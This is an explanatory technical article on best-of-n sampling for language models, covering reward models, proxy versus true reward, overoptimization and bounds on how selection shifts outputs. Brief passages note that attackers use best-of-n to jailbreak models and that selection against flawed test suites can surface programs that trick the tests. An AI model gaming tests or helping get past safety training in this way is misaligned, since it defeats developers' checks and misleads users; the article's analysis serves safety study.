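# Best-of-n selection: how picking the top-scoring sample optimizes for the scorer's criterion

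## How best-of-n selection works

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A language model writes text one fragment at a time and draws each fragment at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers of varying quality. Best-of-n draws n answers, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Engineers also call the method reranking or rejection sampling, though statisticians use "rejection sampling" for a different method.

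The *generator* is the model that produces the answers. Papers often call it the base model or the reference policy. Its n answers are the *candidates*. The *scorer* ranks them and could be another model, a set of software tests or a person. The *criterion* is the property that the scorer's ranking rewards, which may differ from what its designers intended.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n candidates from the generator, all from the same prompt and each independently of the others.
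2. Give each candidate to the scorer, together with the prompt, and record the score.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and throw the rest away.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write this in one line. For a prompt $x$, let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be independent draws from the reference policy, and let $r(x, y)$ be the score of answer $y$. Best-of-n returns

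$$y_{k^*}, \quad \text{where } k^* = \arg\max_{k} \; r(x, y_k).$$

With n = 1 this is just the generator.

For a small example, take n = 8 and the question "Why are winter days shorter than summer days?" Suppose the scorer ranks the eight candidates like this:

| Rank | Candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains the tilt of the Earth's axis in polished paragraphs; gives London eleven hours of midwinter daylight | 2.3 |
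| 2 | Explains the tilt plainly; gives London eight hours | 1.9 |
| 3 | Explains the tilt in two sentences | 1.1 |
| 4 | One correct sentence | 0.7 |
| 5 | Correct but rambling | 0.4 |
| 6 | Confuses the tilt with the speed of the Earth's rotation | 0.1 |
| 7 | Blames the distance from the Sun | −0.6 |
| 8 | Discusses clock changes | −1.2 |

The user sees only the top-scoring answer, not the other seven. The eight scores average about 0.6, so the user's answer has a much higher score from this scorer than a random pick from the eight would have on average. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is selected, so doubling every score would not change the result.

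But the first answer, which won, gives a badly wrong figure for London's midwinter daylight. The correct figure is a little under eight hours, which the second answer gets right. With this scorer, the first answer's polish outweighed the second's accuracy on London.

### Kinds of scorer

For open-ended questions like the one about winter, the usual scorer is a *reward model*, which takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like the answer. It learns from pairwise comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale.

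Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *WebGPT*. They built a version of GPT-3 that browses the web and answers questions with references, and they asked people to compare two of its answers to the same question for accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. This gave them about 21,500 comparisons. They trained the final reward models on around 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. Each reward model began as a copy of the question-answering model. They replaced its last layer so that it output a single number instead of words.

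The link between people's choices and the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a number and assumes that the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Training adjusts the reward model until the chances it implies fit the choices people actually made as closely as possible. As a formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

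If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave that answer 73%, and 1.31 if it gave 73% to the other one. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each answer.

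In the winter example, the first answer scores 0.4 points higher than the second, which corresponds to a 60% chance, by the scorer's estimate, that a person would prefer it. Best-of-n picks the higher-scoring answer however small the lead, so here it discards an answer that an estimated four people in ten would choose. The scores also have no natural zero. Every comparison pairs two answers to the same question, so adding five points to the scores of all the answers to one question would change none of the probabilities. This makes it risky to compare scores across questions, but best-of-n only compares answers within one question.

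The scorer can be much simpler when a machine can check the answer. For code, a *test suite* runs each candidate program and counts the tests it passes. For formal mathematics, a *proof checker* such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic. Scorers like these produce many ties. If three of eight programs pass every test, the choice among them has to be made another way, and if none passes, best-of-n returns a failure. When the check is never wrong, the chance of success is the chance that at least one of the n candidates is correct, called coverage or pass@n.

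Even these scorers have their own criterion, though. A test suite measures whether a sample passes its tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to write. A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should.

A model can also write the tests. A software-repair system from Stanford produces ten candidate edits for each reported bug, and the model writes a test script alongside each edit. The three edits that pass the most tests go to a separate selection step, which picks one. If the model misreads the bug report, the same misreading can end up in both the edit and the test. Trae, which makes a coding agent, also used two scorers in sequence in one of its experiments. It first used regression tests, which check that old features still work, to remove the patches that broke something,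 and then had a language model choose among the rest.

That last step uses the remaining common scorer, a *language model as judge*. No special training is necessary, just a prompt that asks for the best candidate. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, compare the ways to set one up:

- **Pointwise:** the judge grades each candidate separately. Off-the-shelf models are poorly calibrated for this, so it tends to take several grading criteria and an average over more than one call.
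- **Pairwise:** the judge compares candidates two at a time, as in a tournament. Eight candidates make 28 possible pairs, and although there are ways to skip most of them, Bhandari and colleagues still found the cost prohibitive in small-scale trials.
- **Listwise:** the judge receives all the candidates at once and returns the number of the best one. This is what they used, to choose each action of an agent as it worked (most systems wait and choose among finished attempts).

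A listwise judge picks one answer from a list without scoring the candidates, and its choice can depend on which others are in the list or vary from one call to the next. The formula with $r(x, y)$ assumes a fixed score for every answer, so it describes such a judge only approximately.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the score used for selection, and the *true reward* is the quality that score stands in for. In the winter example, the top answer's proxy reward is 2.3, and its true reward would be something like the grade a careful geography teacher would give after looking up the daylight figures.

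The main reason for not using the true reward directly is that it is too expensive to measure. OpenAI explains in a post on Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim for it) that its researchers would like to optimize for things like how helpful a response is or how accurate a claim is, but a person has to check these carefully. So they train a reward model to predict people's judgments, and then optimize the predictions.

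There are therefore two gaps, one between what the reward model predicts and what people would choose, and another between what people choose and what is actually good. The OpenAI post deliberately sets the second aside by treating human preference as the truth, but that gap remains in practice. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages the system to cherry-pick references that the people comparing answers will find convincing, even when those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce this bias, because the bias is in the choices it learned from.

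Selecting for the proxy raises the true reward too, as long as the two rewards mostly agree. With enough selection, the true reward can start to fall while the proxy keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Detecting this requires measuring the true reward separately. Nakano and colleagues asked people to compare finished answers. Because these comparisons are noisy and expensive, they also trained a second "validation" reward model on a different part of the data and used its score as a check on the first.

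### Where developers use it

WebGPT is the best-known early case. Nakano and colleagues started with a model that had learned to browse by imitating human demonstrations, then used the same reward model to improve it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The other left the weights unchanged and returned the highest-scoring of 64 answers. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the original model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learning model's answers.

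Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. Sixty-four attempts use much more computation and visit many more web pages, so the reward model can judge what they found with the benefit of hindsight. The reward model's training data came mainly from imitation and best-of-n systems, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs none. Combining the two gave little extra benefit, so the final system used imitation plus best-of-64. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

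Best-of-64 required 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each for every question. Nakano and colleagues compared small models using many samples with large models using few, and concluded that some selection is usually worth the computation, "but not too much". The efficient combinations they found ranged from best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters to best-of-64 for a model with 175 billion.

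Best-of-n has since found other uses, some of which Beirami and colleagues list. The developers of Llama 2 used best-of-n answers as training examples for the next version of the model. Other researchers use the method as a baseline for more complicated methods. Attackers use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its safety training should prevent, and they give high scores to answers in which the model complies.

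Coding agents now offer best-of-n as an option. OpenAI added it to its agent Codex in June 2025. The announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited people to explore several solutions to a task and pick the best. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a best-of-n setting of one to four attempts, with one as the default. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes a command that gives the same task to several models at once, each in its own isolated copy of the code. According to Cursor, a parent agent then comments on the results and the user picks the winner.

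In these products, the user is the scorer, and the criterion is whatever the user checks before accepting a change, which might be a full test run or a quick skim. Cursor's version also draws each candidate from a different generator, so the candidates no longer come from a single distribution. Coder's *Best of N* departs further from the textbook procedure. When a user of its agent Mux types something like "best of 5", five sub-agents work on the task and a parent agent synthesizes the strongest result, which may combine parts of several attempts.

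Chat products also have parallel modes, which developers describe in less detail. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports an experiment very close to plain best-of-n. With computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model choosing among them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and its score kept improving beyond the limits of majority voting. Anthropic did not offer this method in the product at the time. Majority voting needs no scorer because it returns the most common final answer among the samples. It works when many samples can reach the same answer, as with a multiple-choice question, and fails for essays or programs, where hardly any two are identical.

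Google's Deep Think is loosely related to best-of-n. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits its results to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model can also revise and combine ideas as it works toward an answer, whereas pure best-of-n can only return something that the generator wrote whole. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists a "pro mode" among the capabilities that the GPT-6 models share with GPT-5.6.

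### Optimization without training

Best-of-n optimizes for the scorer's criterion without any training. The generator's weights do not change, but users receive answers from the upper end of the score distribution, as if the model had been trained toward that criterion. Whoever runs a model can therefore change its outputs after the developers have finished training it. The strength of the optimization depends only on n, and the resulting shift in the distribution grows only with the logarithm of n, which makes the method unusually easy to study. OpenAI takes the possibility of such changes seriously for parallel computation in general. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation at the time of use, but still evaluated it separately in certain cases because that setting could materially change the risks.

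## How selection makes rare outputs common

In the winter example, the top score went to a polished answer with a badly wrong figure for London's daylight. Suppose one in twenty of the generator's answers to that question has this flaw, and the scorer ranks those answers above all others. A user who gets a single answer sees the wrong figure 5% of the time. With best-of-8, the generator still makes the mistake in 5% of its answers, but the user sees it whenever at least one of the eight candidates has it, which happens $1 - 0.95^8$ of the time, or about 34%.

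The same kind of calculation works for any behaviour, and requires only knowing where the outputs with that behaviour fall in the scorer's ranking.

### The distribution of the winner

An answer's *quantile* is the share of the generator's output for a prompt that scores no higher than that answer, so an answer at quantile 0.9 matches or beats 90% of what the generator writes. We assume for now that there are no ties and that no single answer makes up much of the output. The quantile of a random draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

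The winner of n draws is the one that lands furthest along. It lands at or below quantile $u$ only if all n draws do, and because the draws are independent, the chance of that is $u$ multiplied by itself n times, or $u^n$. Grossmann (2022), in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, derives this in a few lines for any distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

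$$n\,u^{n-1}$$

The density of a single draw is 1 everywhere on the line, so this expression, $nu^{n-1}$, is also the factor by which selection changes the frequency of answers at quantile $u$. The $n$ counts the chances an answer has to be drawn, and $u^{n-1}$ is the chance that the other $n-1$ candidates all score lower. At the top of the line, $u^{n-1}$ equals 1, so an answer becomes $n$ times as common. At the median with $n = 10$, the factor is $10 \times 0.5^9$, about 0.02, so such answers become about fifty times rarer.

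Selection leaves an answer's frequency unchanged when the factor equals 1. At n = 10, this happens at roughly the 77th percentile, and answers that score higher become more common. At n = 100, only the top 4.5% become more common, and at n = 1,000, only the top 0.7%. These thresholds hold for any generator and any scorer that gives fixed scores without ties, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

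Real answers come in discrete units, though, and for some prompts ("Is 91 prime?") a single answer may take up a large part of the line. Beirami and colleagues give the exact formula for that case. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

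$y$ is selected when all n draws score at most as high as $y$, except when all of them score strictly lower, because then $y$ was not drawn. The proof uses the same line, where each possible answer has a segment as long as its probability and the segments are ordered by score. The rightmost of n random points determines which answer is selected.

Suppose a generator gives a particular answer 20% of the time, while 70% of its output scores lower and 10% scores higher. Best-of-5 returns that answer with probability $0.9^5 - 0.7^5$, about 42%. Best-of-20 returns it only 12% of the time, because 20 samples usually include a higher-scoring answer.

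### Three worked cases

The table follows three behaviours that sit in different parts of the ranking, plus a fourth that has nothing to do with the ranking.

| Behaviour | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outscores everything else | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 90th to 95th percentile of score | 5% | 25% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| Below the median | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
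| Equally common at every score | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a behaviour appears in each sample with probability $p$ and always outscores the alternatives, best-of-n returns it whenever at least one of the $n$ samples has it. This happens with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$, which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small. A behaviour with $p$ = 0.1% needs 693 samples to have an even chance of being returned.

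The coverage formula from the previous section applies here whether or not the behaviour is one we want. With an infallible proof checker, the behaviour is a correct proof. With a flawed test suite, it might be a program that tricks the tests, and the arithmetic is the same unless correct programs also reach the top score, in which case the two compete. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that whether selection finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the generator and the number of draws. Selection can therefore find an exploit without any model learning it or identifying it as one.

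Answers that score well but not at the top, between the 90th and 95th percentiles, win with probability $0.95^n - 0.9^n$. This peaks at about 26% at n = 13 and drops back below the original 5% at n = 58. So a developer who tests a system at n = 10 and finds a habit five times as common as before can't assume that n = 100 will make it worse, because it may almost disappear. A habit that is rare at n = 10 but grows more common at larger n is more worrying. The top-ranked behaviour in the first row appears in only one answer in a hundred at n = 10, which a small test could easily miss.

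An answer below the median is selected only if all n draws land in the bottom half, which has probability $2^{-n}$, or one in 1,024 at n = 10. Beirami and colleagues give the simplest example, a generator with two equally likely outputs, where the worse one is selected with probability $2^{-n}$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that the worst answer to a prompt is selected only if all n draws produce it.

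Sessa and colleagues, who trained models to imitate best-of-n, also noticed that the procedure amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of the quantile, within a limit on how far the outputs may move. A logarithm is steep near zero and much flatter near one, so selection does much more to avoid bad answers than to distinguish among good ones. They conjecture that this, together with the fact that only ranks matter, makes their method harder to exploit than standard reinforcement learning on the same reward model. This is plausible, since an answer gains no more from an extremely high score than from a narrow win. But it gives no protection in the first row of the table, where the exploit only needs the highest score.

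The fourth row describes a behaviour that is unrelated to the ranking. If 0.1% of answers at every score quantile have it, then 0.1% of winners have it too, whatever n is. A preference for British spelling might be like this for some scorers. This condition is hard to meet, though, because the behaviour has to be unrelated to everything the scorer measures.

Real scorers can penalize answers for admitting uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on question-answering and mathematics problems, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and comparing the scores. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer instead reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Best-of-n with such a scorer would make expressions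 of doubt rarer, including justified ones.

### How fast the top score grows

Quantiles give the winner's rank, but how far its score lies above the average depends on the shape of the score distribution, which is usually simplified to a normal distribution (the bell curve). Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n normal draws: 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. Because the curve is symmetric, the highest draw's expected distance above the mean is half that gap, or about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, Grossmann computes an expected distance of 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

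| n | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean | $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The last column is the formula that people usually quote. It is an upper bound, and Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples. At n = 10 it overshoots by almost 40%. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives the correction:

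$$\sqrt{2 \ln n} - \frac{\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln n}}, \quad \gamma \approx 0.577$$

At n = 100 this gives 2.56, close to the true value. The upper bound also holds for normal draws that depend on one another, so it applies even when a system's candidates share some of their work.

Gwern's fitted line may be more useful in practice. Between n = 2 and n = 300, the expected top score is roughly 0.66 + 0.40 ln n, so each doubling of n adds about 0.27 standard deviations. Each doubling also doubles the compute needed for generation, a trade-off that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) aims to manage.

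Large values of n can greatly change what the answers contain even though the average winning score rises slowly. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 raises that average by only 0.73 standard deviations, but it raises the share of answers showing the top-ranked behaviour in the first table from 9.5% to 63%.

### Traits that come along with the score

Selection also changes traits that the scorer doesn't measure, as long as they tend to occur in high-scoring answers. Suppose a trait and the score are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. The trait then splits into two parts:

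$$\text{trait} = r \times \text{score} + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder is independent of the score, and best-of-n selects only on the score, so the remainder still averages zero among the winners. The trait's average therefore shifts by $r$ times the expected top score. Statisticians call the winner's trait value a *concomitant*. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) states the general result and credits it to David and Galambos.

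With $r$ = 0.3, the shift is 0.46 standard deviations at n = 10, 0.75 at n = 100 and 0.97 at n = 1,000. This correlation is weak, with the score accounting for only 9% of the trait's variance. But at n = 100, nearly four in five winners are above the generator's average for the trait, and answers more than two standard deviations above that average make up about 10% of winners, compared with about 2% of all outputs. The trait's spread hardly narrows, so the winners remain varied and a reader who saw only a few might not notice the change.

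However, the winner is usually not the most extreme candidate on the trait. Gwern notes that unless the score and the trait are perfectly correlated, the chance that the same sample ranks first on both falls towards 1/n as n grows.

Selection can use only the variation that the generator supplies, so a shift of a given number of standard deviations is smaller in absolute terms when the candidates are more alike. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a training dataset by having a reward model choose among several answers to each prompt. They sampled those answers with the generator's randomness turned down, which tends to make them alike. If the lengths of the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 20 words, a shift of 0.75 standard deviations adds only 15 words.

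Scorers are known to respond to length, but some favor it and others penalize it. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the padded versions higher, but several newer ones scored them lower, in some cases below wrong answers. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

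Selection can make answers longer even when the scorer penalizes length itself, if longer answers tend to have something else the scorer rewards, such as fuller content.

The normal model is convenient but can mislead about rare behaviours. An identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, avoids the assumption. *The Price Equation Program* gives it in this form, for a trait $z$ whose value in each individual stays the same:

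$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

The change in the trait's average equals its covariance with $w$, the factor by which selection changes each output's frequency. For best-of-n, $w$ is $n u^{n-1}$, which is nearly zero over most of the ranking and rises steeply near the top. The change therefore depends mainly on how the trait varies near the top of the ranking, which an ordinary correlation over all the generator's outputs can miss.

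If scores are normally distributed and the 0.1% behaviour from the first table occupies exactly the top 0.1% of them, its correlation with the score over all outputs is only about 0.11. An auditor would probably dismiss a correlation that small, but at n = 1,000 the behaviour appears in most of the selected answers.

### No event becomes more than n times as likely

There is a limit to all this, and the proof is short. Take any event, such as "the answer contains a threat", and let $p$ be its probability in a single draw. Best-of-n returns an answer with the event only if at least one of the n candidates has it. The chance that at least one of n things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is $np$. So

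$$P(\text{event under best-of-}n) \le n\,p$$

and an event with $p = 0$ never appears at all.

The proof says nothing about how the scorer chooses. The ceiling therefore also covers ties and language-model judges that change their minds from one call to the next. It even covers a scorer that someone has designed to pick out the worst answers. For scorers with fixed scores, the formula for a single answer leads to the same place, since it factorizes as

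$$F^n - (F^-)^n = (F - F^-)\left(F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{n-1}\right)$$

The first bracket is the answer's original probability, and the second has n terms, none greater than 1. Sessa and colleagues write the best-of-n distribution in essentially this way, as the generator's distribution multiplied by a factor of at most n. This limit also means that the KL divergence, a measure of how far the whole distribution has moved, is at most the logarithm of n. Quantilizers, a proposed remedy for overoptimization, rely on a similar inequality.

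Only rare, top-ranked events get near the ceiling. In the first table, the 0.1% behaviour reaches 9.5% at n = 100, against a ceiling of 10%. An event that starts at 50% can at most double, however large n is.

Selection cannot produce an impossible output, but this is limited reassurance for a language model. Wahi observes that a model of the usual kind gives some positive probability to every sequence of words it is allowed to write, so almost nothing is strictly impossible. Selection is unlikely to produce a behaviour when $np$ is small, where $n$ is the number of samples and $p$ is the probability of the behaviour in each one. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear with best-of-64 or even best-of-10,000.

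The ceiling also multiplies when selection is repeated. Sessa and colleagues show that taking the best of N from a generator that already produces best-of-N answers is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-30 answers, and a customer then runs best-of-30 on that model with the same scorer. If the imitation is exact, the result is equivalent to best-of-900, though neither party drew more than 30 samples per answer. The proof requires the returned answer to be one of the n draws, so it doesn't apply to products like Coder's, where a parent agent may write something new from several attempts.

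### "Optimization Amplifies"

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (June 2018) makes a more general argument about rare events to explain why proofs about AI are worth working on, even though experiments give approximately right answers sooner. Garrabrant would rely on experiments for an asteroid or a plague. But a powerful AI system searches through many options and takes extreme ones, so it may end up choosing a case that experiments could otherwise safely neglect. Roughly speaking, a scientist can tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, while a mathematician can tell 99.99% from 100%. Garrabrant argues that the second skill starts to matter under strong optimization.

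Both of the post's examples are cases of best-of-n. In the first, someone draws a million normal numbers and keeps the largest. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (the post's figure of 0.006% is for both tails together), but the largest of the million almost certainly does. The formula for a top-ranked behaviour gives a chance of around two in a hundred trillion that it doesn't. The chance of exceeding 4 is only 0.3% with n = 100 and 3% with n = 1,000, so at the sample sizes that developers of chatbots and coding agents have reported using, the largest draw would still rarely exceed 4.

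The second example is about small errors in the criterion. Draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. Then do the same with 0.501. The two criteria are nearly identical, and Garrabrant says that with ten draws they give nearly identical results, while with a million they give opposite ones. The only thing that distinguishes them is a sliver at one end. With 0.499, any number above 0.998 is further away than every number on the low side, and 0.2% of draws fall in that sliver. When none does, the two ends are equally likely to win. This gives the following chances that the winner comes from the high side:

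| Draws | Furthest from 0.499 | Furthest from 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

So the claim still holds when n is well below a million. A flaw that affects one output in 500 has almost no effect on best-of-10 but determines the result of best-of-1,000.

Best-of-n makes errors common only if they score well. Errors that the scorer marks down disappear, and errors unrelated to the score stay as rare as they were. Best-of-n therefore only partly fits Garrabrant's broader claim, made in a closing note, that any optimization drastically disturbs small probabilities and errors. In practice, developers seldom know in advance which errors will score well, and the correlation of 0.11 above suggests that a routine check might not reveal them.

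Suppose a developer wants a failure to occur in at most 1% of best-of-1,000 answers, whatever the scorer. Selection can multiply the failure rate by at most n, so it is enough for the generator to fail at most once in 100,000 draws. About 300,000 samples without a failure, on the kinds of prompts that users send, would establish that with 95% confidence. The developer could instead test the whole system on 300 best-of-1,000 answers. That takes the same 300,000 draws and a person needs to check only 300 answers, but the result holds only for the scorer tested.

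Either way, this is an experiment, and it is practical for short answers. At n = 1,000,000, it would take 300 million draws. No number of samples is enough if the amount of search is unknown or the system can invent options that the generator would never have written. Garrabrant's case for proof seems strongest in those situations.

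## How far selection moves the output distribution

Selection makes some answers more common and others rarer, and researchers often want a single number for the total change. They usually use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Suppose a system returns answer $y$ with probability $P(y)$, and the generator on its own writes it with probability $Q(y)$. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the system has made that answer more common. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the system returns:

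$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*, where one nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72. If the generator writes a polished answer 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time, and the new system writes each half the time, the divergence is $0.5 \ln 5 + 0.5 \ln 0.556$, or about 0.51 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. According to Beirami and colleagues, developers want a small value because a system that stays close to the generator should keep most of the generator's abilities, including those the scorer doesn't measure.

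### The formula for best-of-n

The density of the winner's quantile, $nu^{n-1}$, is also the factor by which selection changes the frequency of answers at quantile $u$. The KL divergence is therefore the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ over the winners:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du$$

The logarithm splits into $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$. The first part is a constant, and the density integrates to 1, so it contributes $\ln n$. The second part contributes

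$$(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = (n-1)\left[u^n \ln u - \frac{u^n}{n}\right]_0^1 = -\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Adding the two gives

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence would be $\ln n$ if selection made every winner n times as common. Most winners rank slightly below the top, where the increase is smaller, so for large n the divergence is about $\ln n - 1$ nats.

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law describes a simpler case, in which a system draws answers until one lands in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert each value into a simple cut-off.

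| n | KL divergence (nats) | Moves the output as far as keeping only the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 30% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much compute but adds only about four nats. In its post, OpenAI calls this the main limitation of best-of-n, which it considers suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

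### When the formula overstates the shift

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. They list six works that treated it as exact, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Their counterexample is the earlier generator with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence under best-of-n is $\ln 2$ minus a term that approaches zero as n grows. At n = 8 the true divergence is 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. At n = 1,000 it is 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91. The divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, because selection can at most raise an output's probability from 50% to 100%.

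The derivation above goes wrong here because it treats every point on the quantile line as a different answer, when each real answer takes up a segment of the line. The winning point tends to land towards the right-hand end of its segment, and the integral counts this as movement even though every point in the segment gives the same answer.

For any generator with a finite set of answers, the true divergence eventually levels off at $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the top-scoring answer. If that answer makes up 5% of the output, the limit is 3.0 nats. The divergence can also rise unevenly as n grows. Beirami and colleagues built a case with 200 possible outputs, in which the best, second-best and third-best have probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10. The divergence flattens out once the third-best answer is selected nearly every time. It rises again when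 n reaches about 1,000 and the second-best starts to appear in the samples, and once more around 100,000, when the best does.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, on a few everyday requests. For "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers make up much of the output, the formula was already loose at about n = 20.

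They also prove a guarantee for the opposite case. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is accurate whenever $n^2\delta$ is small. At n = 64, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if no answer has a probability above about one in 80,000. At n = 1,000, the limit is one in 20 million. Long answers usually meet this condition easily. For example, if the generator gives each of 100 text fragments an 80% chance, the whole text has a probability of about two in ten billion. The condition is also stricter than necessary. When all answers are equally likely, the formula stays close as long as n is well below the number of answers.

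For the cases in between, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the generator's own probability for the answer that best-of-n returned. Call that probability $\varepsilon$. The estimator treats the returned answer as a single segment at the top of the line and everything below it as continuous:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right) + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

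A developer runs best-of-n several times and averages the results. In the two-output example at n = 8, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 gives 0.672, very near the true 0.668. The estimate never exceeds the old formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this. Individual estimates vary a lot when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in only some runs.

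Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound differently. An exponential random number, passed through a suitable increasing function, has the same distribution as the score of a random answer. The best of n scores is then distributed like that function applied to the largest of n exponentials. Applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence for best-of-n is at most the divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one, which equals the formula above. The proof allows different answers to share a score, and shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers with distinct, continuously distributed scores.

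This bound, like the n-fold ceiling on single events, holds for any selection rule, because a rule can only return one of the candidates. Best-of-n with fixed scores returns an answer from a top slice of the ranking whenever at least one candidate falls in that slice, so no other rule for choosing among n independent candidates can move the distribution further.

Mroueh's method also gives limits for other measures of distance, which weigh the changes differently.

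| Measure | What it averages or compares | Limit for best-of-n | At n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | log of how much more common the returned answers became | $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ | 3.17 |
| Forward KL | log of how much rarer the generator's answers became | $n - 1 - \ln n$ | 58.8 |
| Chi-squared | squared change in frequency | $\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$ | 31.3 |
| Total variation | largest change in any event's probability | $n^{-\frac{1}{n-1}} - n^{-\frac{n}{n-1}}$ | 0.92 |
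| Hellinger | squared gap between square roots of the probabilities | $\frac{2(1-\sqrt n)^2}{n+1}$ | 1.51 |
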